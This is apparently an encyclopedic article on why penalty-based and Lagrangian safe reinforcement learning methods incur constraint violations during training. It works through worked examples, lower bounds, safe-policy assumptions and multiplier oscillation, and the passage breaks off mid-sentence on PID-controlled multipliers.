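# Constraint violations during training in penalty-based safe reinforcement learning

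## Safe exploration, penalties, budgets and shields

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping the agent from doing harm while it is still learning. A constraint violation during training is a failure of safe exploration in which the agent does something a safety rule forbids.

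Suppose a wheeled robot has to learn to cross a room to a marked goal without hitting a wall. It begins with more or less random movements and adjusts them according to a score. If walls affect that score only through a deduction after each collision, the robot has to collide at least once before the deduction can change its behavior. A collision in a simulator does no physical damage, but one on a real machine can break the robot or hurt someone nearby.

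### States, rewards and costs

At each time step the robot is in a *state*, which might include its position, heading and speed. It chooses an *action*, such as a command to its two motors, and receives a *reward*, a number that is higher when the robot gets closer to the goal. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. Training consists of running a policy, recording the rewards and changing the policy, many thousands of times. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. It might last 1,000 steps, after which the robot goes back to the start. The total reward in an episode varies with the starting position and with chance, so researchers use its expected value under a policy, J_r(π). A *value function* gives the total reward the robot can expect from a particular state onwards if it follows π.

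*Exploration* means trying actions to find out what they do. A robot must explore to find the goal. But Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent unsure of its surroundings can pick a harmful action while exploring. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives no guarantee against harmful actions after training either.

States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a second signal, the *cost* c, and a limit on it, the *budget* d. The cost is separate from the reward. Usually it is 1 at a step where the agent does something forbidden, here touching a wall, and 0 at every other step. Each forbidden step is a *violation*. Over an episode of T steps the expected total cost is

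J_c(π) = E_π[c(s_0, a_0) + c(s_1, a_1) + … + c(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})],

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t. With a 0/1 cost this is simply the expected number of violations per episode. The task is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

### Three ways to enforce the prohibition

The simplest is a *penalty method*, in which the designer subtracts a fixed amount P from the reward at each violation and otherwise trains the robot as usual. For example, suppose every step takes one point off the reward, to encourage the robot to finish quickly. A short route beside a wall takes 10 steps and scrapes the wall on one trip in five, while a detour takes 14 steps and never touches it. The short route is worth −10 − 0.2P on average and the detour −14, so the detour is better only if P exceeds 20. If P is below 20, the short route remains the best one, however long training lasts.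 The designer can't work out this threshold from the safety rule alone, because it depends on the length of the detour and the frequency of the scrapes, and the robot has yet to discover either.

A *budget method* starts from d and adjusts the pressure on cost as training goes on. In the widely used Lagrangian version, the agent maximises J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), where λ is a *multiplier* on the cost. After each round of training the multiplier moves:

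λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

with η as a step size. It rises while cost is over budget and falls while cost is under. Give the robot a budget of 0.1 scrapes per trip and start λ at zero. The robot first learns the short route, at 0.2 scrapes per trip; λ climbs in response, and once it has passed 20 the detour becomes the better choice. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, observe: a multiplier that never leaves its starting value. The designer no longer has to guess the 20. The adjustment, however, responds to measured cost, so the robot has to scrape the wall for it to happen at all. Some budget methods work without a gradually adjusted multiplier. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), for one, restricts each update to policies whose predicted cost stays within d, and it makes that prediction from episodes which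 the current policy has already run.

A *shield* acts on the robot's commands and need not change the score. It sits between the agent and the motors and uses a model or a set of rules, supplied in advance, to block or replace unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. For the robot, a floor plan and a braking distance might be enough. If the agent commands full speed too close to a wall, the shield applies the brakes. Alternatively, the shield can give the agent a list of the safe actions in the current state and let it choose among them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed both arrangements for learning agents. It computes the shield before training begins, so the shield works from the first step. A shield protects only against hazards that its model covers, so if the floor plan leaves out a glass door, the robot can drive into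 it. Some shields allow a small risk instead of ruling it out completely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) deals with settings where chance plays a part and a designer asks only that the probability of reaching a bad state stay small.

### Violations and budget breaches

A training run can be called safe because its final policy is safe, because the average policy during training stayed within budget, or because no violation ever happened. The same run can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

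If a robot trains in a simulator before it enters a real room, it may only matter that its final policy satisfies the constraint. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) call this "safe convergence" in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*. They reserve "safe exploration" for satisfying the constraint throughout training, and note that people commonly conflate the two. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) further distinguishes "relaxed feasibility", which lets the final policy exceed the budget by a small margin, from "strict feasibility", which allows no violation.

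The average cost over training can be within budget even when many episodes exceed it. Suppose the budget is 25 wall contacts per episode, and the robot makes 100 contacts in each of its first 200 episodes and 5 in each of the remaining 800. The final policy is well within budget, and the average over the whole run is also within it, at 24 contacts per episode. Yet the robot was at four times the budget for a fifth of the training, and it hit the wall 24,000 times in all. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes how episodes under budget offset those over it when researchers add up expected cost minus budget across episodes, so a policy that alternates between the two can end with a total of zero.

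The average conceals *budget breaches*, which are points in training at which the current policy's expected episode cost is above the budget. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, rule out breaches by requiring J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every policy π_n that the agent runs, from the first episode on. Much of the theoretical literature uses "constraint violation" to mean an excess over the budget, so a run with "zero violation" can still contain many violations in the plain sense of forbidden steps.

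By definition, whenever d is above zero, an agent can stay within its budget throughout training and still accumulate violations. A robot that hits the wall 10 times in every episode stays within a budget of 25, but over 1,000 episodes it hits the wall 10,000 times. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei set d at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps and trained their simpler simulated robots for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. An agent exactly at the limit throughout would have committed about 250,000 unsafe steps without breaching the budget. Because J_c is an expectation, single episodes may also run well over 25 without breaching it.

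*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations. The expected total used above is among the more lenient. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. The strictest formulations require the cost to stay under its limit at every step with probability one, and researchers have used them with planetary exploration and medical treatment in mind. A small budget gives some of this protection, because the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. With d = 0.1, at most one episode in ten should contain a collision, but that still allows about 100 collisions over 1,000 episodes. The budget rules out violations with probability one only when d = 0 and cost is never negative. Every policy in training then has to meet that limit,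 including the one the robot starts with, before it has learned anything.

### The 2019 argument for constraints over fixed penalties

The CMDP is older than deep reinforcement learning; the mathematician Eitan Altman wrote the standard treatment of it in 1999. Most successes of reinforcement learning up to 2019 had come from simulators, where mistakes have no consequences. Ray and colleagues considered safe exploration urgent because they expected that systems that deal with people would be too hard to simulate well and would have to learn in the real world. They therefore proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, and released Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks that keep reward and cost separate.

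They had two objections to a fixed penalty. One is that a safety requirement does not translate into a value of P that anyone can check before training. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may produce an agent that learns nothing, such as a robot that stays where it is. If the rule for the robot with two routes allows 0.1 scrapes per trip, the best policy takes the short route on half of its trips, averaging 12 steps. No value of P makes that policy the only optimal one. Below 20 the robot does best by always taking the short route, and above 20 by always taking the detour, while at exactly 20 every mixture earns the same.

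Ramirez and colleagues have since extended this objection to deep learning at large. They argue that a penalty coefficient sets the trade-off between performance and the requirement, but doesn't determine what level of the requirement the trained model will reach. In a small example (minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with sin x held below a limit), every fixed coefficient gives a solution at one end of the range or the other, while the correct solution lies in between. In a practical case, where a neural network had to lose half of its parameters, searching for the right coefficient took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can need only one. They limit the argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept penalties for preferences. Their evidence concerns the trained model, not an agent's behaviour during training.

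Ray and colleagues' other objection from 2019 was that even a penalty that leads to a perfectly safe policy in the end takes no account of a requirement to be safe throughout training. This seems right, but it applies to more than penalties. They held that constraints answer both objections provided that exploration itself satisfies the constraints, and they conceded that the CMDP does not by itself ensure this. The designer wants every policy in training to stay within the budget, but the algorithm still has to achieve that, and the Lagrangian robot above began by going over budget. They also concluded that standard model-free methods, which learn without predicting what the environment will do, "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them" if they have no memory of past transitions to relearn from.

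Critics of constrained reinforcement learning also objected that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a badly written one produces an unsafe agent just as a badly written reward does. Ray and colleagues replied that agents can learn cost functions from human data too, and that a prohibition such as not striking people carries over between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product. This reply addresses how to specify the rule, but not how often the agent breaks it during training.

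This suggests that an agent learns from penalties by committing violations, which a shield can prevent. Early support comes from a simulated delivery task that Könighofer and colleagues describe, in which a drone on a grid has to avoid buildings and a second drone. They trained one agent with a shield and one without, and deducted reward for safety violations. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions after having many, while the shielded agent had none and learned in a fraction of the time. However, a small grid with a known layout strongly favours a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in another set of grid worlds, an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training. The shielded agents there also committed a small number.

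The comparison is also uneven because the shielded agent starts with knowledge that the penalised agent lacks. Alshiekh and colleagues state that only external knowledge can keep an exploring agent out of every undesirable state. Vignola and colleagues argue that safe exploration without prior knowledge is not a well-posed problem, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the environment. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the knowledge behind a shield is often a model of how the environment behaves, a set of states known to be safe, or an outside supervisor. The penalised agent may violate constraints more because it lacks this knowledge than because it is trained with a penalty.

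## Why a penalty cannot prevent the first violation

An agent that learns from penalties starts training without knowing which actions are forbidden. The designer has written the rule into the cost signal, but the agent receives that signal only for actions it takes. Until the robot from the previous section first touches a wall, every cost in its records is zero, just as it would be if touching walls carried no penalty. Increasing the penalty P does not change this, because P times zero is zero. The robot therefore has to touch a wall, or something it treats as similar, before it can learn to avoid walls.

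### A forbidden shortcut

Suppose an agent keeps coming to a place where it can take either a safe path or a forbidden shortcut. It holds an estimate of what each is worth and takes the one with the higher estimate. The safe path is worth 0.5, and the agent already knows this. The shortcut pays 1 minus the penalty, and the agent's estimate for it, Q, starts at 1. Each time the agent takes the shortcut, it moves Q a tenth of the way towards the payment it has just received:

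Q ← Q + 0.1 × [(1 − P) − Q].

With P = 1 the shortcut pays nothing, so after n violations Q is 0.9^n. Six violations leave it at 0.53, still above the safe path, and the seventh brings it down to 0.48. With P = 10 the shortcut pays −9, and a single violation takes Q from 1 to 0. For any penalty,

Q after n violations = 1 − P(1 − 0.9^n).

At n = 0 this equals 1 whatever P is, so the agent always takes the shortcut at least once.

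| Penalty P | Shortcut pays | Violations before the safe path wins | Total over 100 unrelated places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | the agent never stops | no limit |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 18 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 700 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 300 |
| 10 | −9 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | −999 | 1 | 100 |

A larger penalty reduces the number of repeat violations. Once P is above 5 there are no repeats, so raising it further has no benefit. The last column applies if the agent meets 100 such shortcuts and nothing it learns at one carries over to the next.

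Most learning agents also explore at random. If this agent ignores its estimates on 5% of visits and chooses either path with equal probability, it violates the constraint on average 25 times per 1,000 visits, even after it has learned to avoid the shortcut. A larger penalty doesn't reduce this number, because it changes only the estimates, which random choices don't use. Exploring less over time reduces the number of violations. If the chance of a random choice on the nth visit is 1/n, the expected number of violations from random choices over 1,000 visits is about 3.7.

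The starting estimate also matters. An agent that started with Q at 0 would take the safe path from the beginning and, without random picks, would never violate the rule. But a low starting estimate for every untried action treats them all as bad, so the agent would also pass over a harmless shortcut worth 1 and never learn its value. A designer who lowers the estimate only for the forbidden shortcuts has in effect given the agent their locations.

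In the example the penalty follows every time, but accidents are often rarer. If a shortcut leads to a collision on one trip in a hundred, there is a 61% chance that the first 50 trips pass without one. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) decided against using the observed variation in an action's costs to judge whether it is safe, because an unsafe action can show no variation until the first costly outcome.

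### What generalisation changes

If the agent recognises all 100 shortcuts as the same kind of thing, it can keep one estimate for all of them. This reduces the total number of violations from 700 to seven with P = 1, and from 100 to one with P = 10, but it doesn't prevent the first violation.

Sharing an estimate also spreads mistakes. Suppose that half of the shortcuts are harmless and the agent tries a forbidden one first. With P = 10, it then abandons all 100 and loses half a point at each of the 50 harmless ones. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports a similar effect in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network supplies the estimates. Penalties for early failures made the agent so cautious that it avoided the water in its environment but didn't complete its task. The network gave uniformly low values to states and didn't distinguish risky states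 from less risky ones.

Generalisation can prevent the first violation if the cost is graded. Suppose a robot must be able to stop within 0.3 metres, and its stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. If it stops in 0.08 metres from 0.4 metres per second, it can infer that it would need 0.5 metres at 1 metre per second, and avoid that speed without trying it. A cost that is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise does not allow this inference, because it is 0 at every safe speed. The prediction also requires the robot to know the square law and the floor to have the same grip throughout.

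### A lower bound that applies to every algorithm

A less crude learner than the agent with the shortcut would need fewer violations, but Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) proved a limit on this improvement in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*. The limit applies to any algorithm that must learn from experience which states are unsafe, whether or not it uses a penalty.

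In their setting there are S states, and training lasts for K episodes of H steps each. T now stands for the number of steps in the whole of training, HK, and not for the length of one episode as in the previous section. Every state s has an expected cost c(s) between 0 and 1, and it is unsafe if c(s) exceeds a threshold τ. When the agent arrives in a state, it observes the cost with random noise added. The *step-wise violation* over K episodes is

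C(K) = Σ_k Σ_h (c(s_h^k) − τ)₊,

where s_h^k is the state at step h of episode k, and (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Because of the ₊, a very safe step cannot make up for an unsafe one, as it can when violations cancel out in an average. If c is 1 in forbidden states and 0 elsewhere, and τ is 0, then C(K) is the number of forbidden steps. In general it measures an amount: ten steps at 0.1 above the threshold add as much as one step at 1 above it.

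*Regret* is the reward the agent forgoes during training because it does not run the best safe policy from the start. If V* is the expected reward of that policy in one episode, and V_k is the expected reward of the policy the agent runs in episode k, then regret is the sum of V* − V_k over all K episodes. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode is at most H.

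By the theorem, if an algorithm's expected regret is at most HK/24 in every environment, then its expected violation in at least one environment is Ω(√(ST)), meaning at least some constant times √(ST). The regret condition is lenient, since it lets the agent give up about 4% of the highest conceivable reward. The condition is necessary because an agent that does nothing useful may be able to avoid all violations.

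The proof uses several environments that are hard to tell apart. In each, the agent spends the first third of an episode moving through a branching tree to one of n end states, where n is at least about half of S, and stays there for the remaining H′ = 2H/3 steps. The cost threshold is 1/2. End state 1 has a cost of 1/2, so it is safe, but it gives no reward. Every other end state gives a reward of 1 at each step. In environment 1, all the rewarding end states have a cost of 1/2 + Δ, so they are unsafe. Environment i is the same except that end state i has a cost of 1/2, which makes it both safe and rewarding.

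An agent must go somewhere other than end state 1 in most episodes to keep its regret low in environment i, but it must keep returning to end state 1 to avoid violations in environment 1. It can tell the two environments apart only by the noisy costs at end state i. In environment 1, the agent has K episodes to divide among n − 1 unsafe end states, so at least one of them receives no more than K/(n − 1) visits on average. Xiong and colleagues take i to be that one and set Δ = √((n − 1)/(4KH′)), which is small enough that this many visits can't reliably distinguish 1/2 + Δ from 1/2. An algorithm with low regret in environment i therefore has a probability of about 6% or more of spending at least half of its episodes in unsafe end states if it is actually in environment 1. Half of the episodes add KH′Δ/2 to the violation, which is a multiple of √(ST).

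For example, with 100 unsafe end states and a million steps spent in end states, Δ is 0.005 and the expected violation is at least 147. If training lasts a hundred times longer, Δ falls to 0.0005 and the minimum violation rises tenfold, to about 1,470. The minimum number of unsafe steps rises a hundredfold, from about 29,000 to about 2.9 million. The minimum violation grows only with the square root of T because each unsafe step in the longer run violates the constraint by less.

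This worst case is contrived because it requires Δ to shrink as training gets longer, so that the unsafe states are always just far enough above the threshold to matter but too close to it to detect. With a hazard like a wall, Δ does not shrink as training gets longer.

### Unsafe states clearly above the threshold

Xiong and colleagues also designed an algorithm, SUCBVI, whose violation comes close to the lower bound. It starts by regarding every state as safe. For each state it computes the average cost observed so far and subtracts a margin,

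√((2/N) log(SK/δ)),

where N is the number of visits and δ is the probability of error that the designer accepts. It classes a state as unsafe only when the result is still above τ. It then works backwards through the episode to find states that are harmless in themselves but from which every action might lead into danger, such as a car's approach to a bend at too high a speed. Among the actions that remain, it picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. The only thing it takes for granted is that some safe policy exists from the starting state. Xiong and colleagues write that zero violation is impossible for such an agent, because it knows nothing about its environment at the beginning.

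Ignoring logarithms, the violation of SUCBVI is at most of order √(ST) + S²AH², where A is the number of actions. The S²AH² term arises when an action leads to a state that it has not led to before. This can happen at most S²AH times, and each occurrence can cause violations in at most one episode of H steps, which gives S²AH × H = S²AH².

The √(ST) term disappears if every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed gap. A state with an excess of g can be mistaken for safe for at most about (8/g²) log(SK/δ) visits, after which the margin is too small to mask the excess. Each visit adds g to the violation, so the state adds at most about (8/g) log(SK/δ) in total. A larger excess lowers this bound because the limit on visits shrinks faster than the violation per visit grows.

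With 100 states, 10,000 episodes, δ = 0.05 and g = 0.1, the gap-dependent bound allows about 13,400 visits to each unsafe state. Training for a hundred times as many episodes raises this limit by only 27%, whereas a bound that grows with √T would rise tenfold. The gap-dependent bound contains log K because the agent's estimates have to hold in every episode at once, so it is not strictly independent of T, although Xiong and colleagues describe it that way. For practical purposes, the violation levels off.

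The agent makes thousands of visits because the cost signal is noisy. If the signal were exact, one visit would be enough to identify an unsafe state, and the agent would commit one violation for each hazard it cannot infer from another, as with the shortcuts under a large penalty.

Random exploration does worse still. At 25 violations per 1,000 visits, its total grows in proportion to T, whereas SUCBVI eventually stops visiting clearly unsafe states. Better exploration can therefore prevent some of a penalised agent's violations without prior knowledge, but not those that give the agent its first information about each hazard.

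A robot with a camera may never see the same state twice, so bounds that depend on the number of states S are of little use to it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) replaced the list of states with m numerical features and assumed that the cost is a weighted sum of them. What the agent learns about the cost in one state then also applies to states with similar features, and the violation of their algorithm is at most of order H√(mK), even with infinitely many states. They still consider violation unavoidable for an agent that starts with no knowledge, and give a lower bound of Ω(√(HK)).

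Their algorithm happens to be a penalty method with a penalty that grows without limit. At each step the agent picks the action with the highest value of

estimated reward to come − Z × (estimated cost)₊,

and Z is never smaller than the number of the current episode. By episode 1,000 the penalty weight is at least 1,000. Yet the agent can still choose an unsafe action that it has not tried, because the algorithm deliberately estimates costs on the low side where it has little data. For an action unlike anything in its records the estimated cost can be zero or less, which leaves Z with nothing to multiply.

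Wei and colleagues recommend trying doubtful actions early, so that most of training takes place after the agent has learned to avoid the bad ones. This is reasonable if a violation means scraping a wall, but less so if it destroys the robot. Their models do not include that possibility, since the agent returns to the start and continues after every episode, whatever happened in it.

### Starting from a policy known to be safe

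The lower bound assumes that the agent starts with no knowledge. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) gave the agent a starting policy. This policy must be *strictly safe*, meaning its expected episode cost c₀ is strictly below the budget d. With such a policy, their algorithm OptPess-LP keeps every policy in training within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ.

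The algorithm begins by running the known policy repeatedly. It uses the data to estimate cost pessimistically, adding a margin for uncertainty where SUCBVI subtracts one. At first the margins are so wide that even the known policy appears to exceed the budget d. The algorithm keeps running this policy until the policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d. From then on, policies that differ slightly from the known one also have pessimistic costs within d, and the algorithm picks the one among them with the highest optimistic reward. As new data narrow the margins, the set of permitted policies expands.

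Because the known policy's expected cost c₀ is below the budget d, the agent can try an untested policy rarely enough to keep its expected cost within budget even in the worst case. Suppose the known policy never breaks the rule, the budget is 0.5 forbidden steps per episode, and an episode lasts 10 steps. The untested policy might break the rule at all 10 steps. If the agent follows it in each episode with a probability of 5%, and the known policy otherwise, the expected cost is at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is within budget.

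Liu and colleagues therefore use "zero violation" to mean zero budget breaches, and their agent can still learn about a hazard by running into it if the budget allows. The method also cannot work with a budget of zero, because it has to start from a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, and costs are never negative.

Xiong and colleagues' end states show the same problem for a rule that applies at every step. Even if the agent knew that end state 1 was safe, it could stay there without violations but could never find out whether a better end state was also safe, because end state 1 lies exactly at the threshold and leaves no room for experiments.

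A rule without any such allowance requires more detailed knowledge. Wei and colleagues describe two earlier methods that, with high probability, obey a step-by-step rule throughout training. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) assume a known safe action for every state. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) instead assume a known network of states and actions within which every transition is safe. Both methods also require the cost to be a linear function of known features, so that the measured costs of safe actions help estimate those of untried ones. The robot that predicted its stopping distance relied on the same kind of assumption.

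### What the assumption costs

Somebody has to supply the safe policy. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, argue that this is usually possible in practice, because many systems have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. The robot in the room can safely stand still, but a drone in flight falls if it cuts its motors, and a car in the fast lane has no safe way to do nothing either. Work on deep reinforcement learning, such as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), also starts from safe policies.

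The policy must also be safe by a known margin. Liu and colleagues' main version of OptPess-LP takes c₀ as an input, although they show how to relax this. The number of episodes for which it may have to repeat the known policy is at most of order

H⁴S³A / min((d − c₀)², d − c₀).

For a tiny problem with 10 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps and a margin of 0.5, this comes to 160 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the margin quadruples that number. The figure is an upper bound from a proof, and a real run could need far fewer episodes. The guarantee relies on the agent repeating a policy already known to be safe, and earning no more reward than that policy does, until its estimates are good enough to try anything else.

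After this phase the agent continues to forgo reward. Its regret over K episodes is of order (H³/(d − c₀))√(S³AK), so a narrower margin means more lost reward throughout learning. Some of this may be due to the algorithm or its analysis. According to *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best available lower bound is the one for learning without constraints, H^1.5 √(SAK), which grows much more slowly with the number of states and doesn't depend on the margin.

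In 2025, Stradi and colleagues proved a lower bound on regret for any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than the square root of the number of episodes. The bound depends on the margin, which is the largest amount by which any policy can stay below all the limits at once. If even the most cautious policy is only just within the limits, an agent that keeps its violations this low has to learn slowly.

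They also cite Bernasconi and colleagues (2022), who showed that without further assumptions, no algorithm can both satisfy the constraints in every episode with high probability and bring its average regret per episode towards zero. This holds even for bandit problems, which have a single state and a handful of actions. Achieving both requires some prior knowledge, though not necessarily of a policy. Liu and colleagues list an earlier method, C-UCRL, that reaches zero violation because it starts with the exact probabilities of moving from one state to another.

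Zuo and colleagues asked in October 2026 how many times an agent has to take an unsafe action before it can rule that action out. They proved, for a family of simple tree-shaped environments, that any reliable rule needs on average at least on the order of (1/g²) log(1/δ) tries to exclude an action whose expected cost is above the threshold by g. Some actions are within the threshold themselves but occasionally lead to a state that has no safe way out. If this happens with probability p, the number of tries needed to recognise the dead end is divided by p. An action that leads to a dead end once in a thousand times therefore takes a thousand times as many tries to exclude, most of them harmless.

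These figures apply to an agent that stops using an action only after proving it unsafe. An agent can also stop without this proof because a safe alternative earns more reward. But Zuo and colleagues also showed that searching for unsafe actions reduces reward even when every safe policy earns a perfectly predictable amount. Their algorithm requires that a safe policy exist, but not that one be known, and it allows violations during training. With a fixed gap between unsafe costs and the threshold, its total violation grows only with powers of log K, much like that of SUCBVI.

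### Finding a safe policy by violating the rule

An agent without a known safe policy can look for one first. In another of Stradi and colleagues' algorithms, the agent uses a limited number of episodes to estimate a strictly safe policy and its costs, and may exceed the limits during this phase. It then mixes this policy with ones that aim for higher reward, cautiously enough to stay within the limits. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach. With high probability, every policy after its estimation phase is safe, so the total violation is at most the number of episodes in that phase times the largest possible excess in one episode, however long training continues.

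Liu and colleagues also have a version for an agent that knows a strictly safe policy exists and what it costs, but not what the policy is. The algorithm aims for a budget slightly below the real one and narrows the gap during training. The total excess over budget stays below a fixed limit regardless of the number of episodes, though episodes under budget can offset those over it in this total. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm breaks the constraint in its initial episodes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) also uses a safety margin that shrinks during training, and obtains a nearly constant total excess without such offsetting.

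A fixed number of early violations may be acceptable when a robot trains in simulation, if training produces a safe policy. These violations are a more serious problem on a physical robot, because they happen when the agent has the least data about what it might hit.

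## How budget methods overshoot while the penalty adjusts

An agent can go over budget even when it knows exactly which actions are forbidden, because a budget method must also learn how heavily to weigh cost against reward. The Lagrangian method increases this weight in response to overspending, so the agent stays over budget for a while before the weight is high enough. These violations are in addition to the ones that first reveal each hazard.

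### The multiplier in a worked example

In each round of training, the Lagrangian method estimates J_c from recent episodes, updates the multiplier,

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

and trains the policy for a while to maximise J_r − λ(J_c − d). Because λd is the same for every policy, the policy learns as though each violation carried a fixed penalty of λ. The max keeps λ from turning negative, which would reward violations.

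Take a robot with a budget of 25 wall contacts per episode, and assume that its policy responds at once to any multiplier, with

J_c = 45 − 10λ.

Without a penalty the robot makes 45 contacts per episode, and a multiplier of 2 would bring it down to its budget of 25. The designer doesn't know this, so λ starts at 0 and the first excess over budget is 20. If η is 0.01, the first update raises λ by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, and contacts fall by 2, to 43. The excess is now 18, so the next update raises λ by 0.18 and contacts fall by 1.8. Each update shrinks the excess by a tenth.

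| Step size η | Cost before each update | Total excess over budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45, 43, 41.2, 39.6, … | 200 |
| 0.05 | 45, 35, 30, 27.5, … | 40 |
| 0.1 | 45, 25, 25, 25, … | 20 |
| 0.2 | 45, 5, 45, 5, … | no limit |

The first three totals follow from the update rule. Each update raises the multiplier by η times the current excess, so for the multiplier to rise from 0 to 2, the excesses must add up to 2/η. If the robot runs 20 episodes between updates, a total of 200 means 4,000 wall contacts over the budget.

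A larger step size reduces the total only up to a point. With η = 0.2, the first update raises λ to 4, twice as high as necessary, and cost drops to 5. The robot is now 20 under budget, so the next update returns λ to 0 and cost to 45, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The average cost of 25 meets the budget, but every second policy exceeds it by 20.

Real policies take time to respond. If the robot's policy reacts one update late, the previously ideal step size of 0.1 makes the cost cycle through 45, 45, 25, 5, 5 and 25. When cost first reaches the budget, λ has already risen to 4, because cost was still high at the previous measurement. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, call this dual lag, where small multipliers lead to unsafe behaviour and large ones later make the agent too cautious.

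A designer can shorten the climb by starting λ closer to its final value. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a simulated robot that had to reach a target among five obstacles. During training, 27% of the policies met the safety constraint when λ started at 0, and 85% did when it started at 4. For a two-wheeled robot that has to turn before it can change direction, the figures were 2% and 83%. The designer still has to guess the starting value, as with a fixed penalty, but later updates to λ can correct the guess.

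### When safe episodes offset unsafe ones

By the standard of most proofs about Lagrangian methods, the alternation between 45 and 5 is a success. These proofs limit the *weak violation*, which adds up the excess of every policy, including negative values:

weak violation = Σ_k (J_c(π_k) − d).

The *strong violation* leaves out the negative values:

strong violation = Σ_k (J_c(π_k) − d)₊.

After 1,000 updates with η = 0.2, the weak violation is 0 and the strong violation is 10,000. With η = 0.01, both are about 200.

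Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, attribute the gap to the optimisation method, not to loose proofs. The policies circle around the solution, and only their average approaches it. In their simulations, a larger learning rate made the standard method oscillate faster, but no learning rate made the oscillations smaller. The result differs from the worked example because the policy in these simulations changes gradually, with the same step size as the multiplier. The multiplier rises while cost is over budget, so it peaks when cost reaches the budget, and cost keeps falling. A smaller step size slows the policy and the multiplier equally.

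In 2020 Efroni and colleagues had asked whether any efficient method that adjusts policy and multiplier together could make strong violation grow more slowly than the number of episodes K. Müller and colleagues proved that one can, for problems with a finite number of states and actions. Their method adds something like friction. The policy earns a small bonus, weighted by τ, for choosing its actions more randomly, and each update first shrinks the multiplier:

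λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_c − d),

with λ limited to a range from 0 to a fixed maximum. The friction introduces an error of its own, because a multiplier that keeps shrinking needs a steady excess of τλ to hold it up. With τ = 0.1 and a small step size, the robot in the worked example would settle at about 25.2 contacts instead of 25. Müller and colleagues therefore choose a smaller τ for longer training, but weaker friction also takes longer to stop the swings.

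The strong violation is at most of order K^0.93, so the bound on the average excess per episode shrinks as K^−0.07. Halving that bound takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. Methods that solve a linear program to choose each policy achieve order √K, so halving their bound takes only four times as many episodes, but they are harder to apply to large problems.

Müller and colleagues describe their guarantee as safety in most episodes. Each episode in which the policy exceeds the budget by at least some tolerance ε adds at least ε to the strong violation, so there can be at most about K^0.93/ε such episodes. Their share of all episodes is then at most about K^−0.07/ε, which approaches zero as training continues. If the algorithm aims for a slightly tighter budget, the same bound guarantees that most policies are strictly within the real one.

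However, the share may fall extremely slowly. With ε = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, its upper limit is 38% after a million episodes and drops below 1% only after more than 10^28. Müller and colleagues do not claim safety in every episode, because the agent still has to discover which actions are unsafe.

Their method did much better in simulation than the bound suggests. They tested it on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, designed so that reward and safety conflict. The standard method kept swinging over budget, while the new method's swings died down. They chose the step size and τ for these runs by experiment, because the theorem's values need many episodes to show any benefit. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, discussed in the previous section, has since proved a much stronger bound.

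### Multipliers that react sooner

The plain multiplier is slow because it is a running sum of every excess so far. In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel borrowed a remedy from control engineering, the PID controller, whose name stands for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. With e for the current excess over budget, the multiplier becomes

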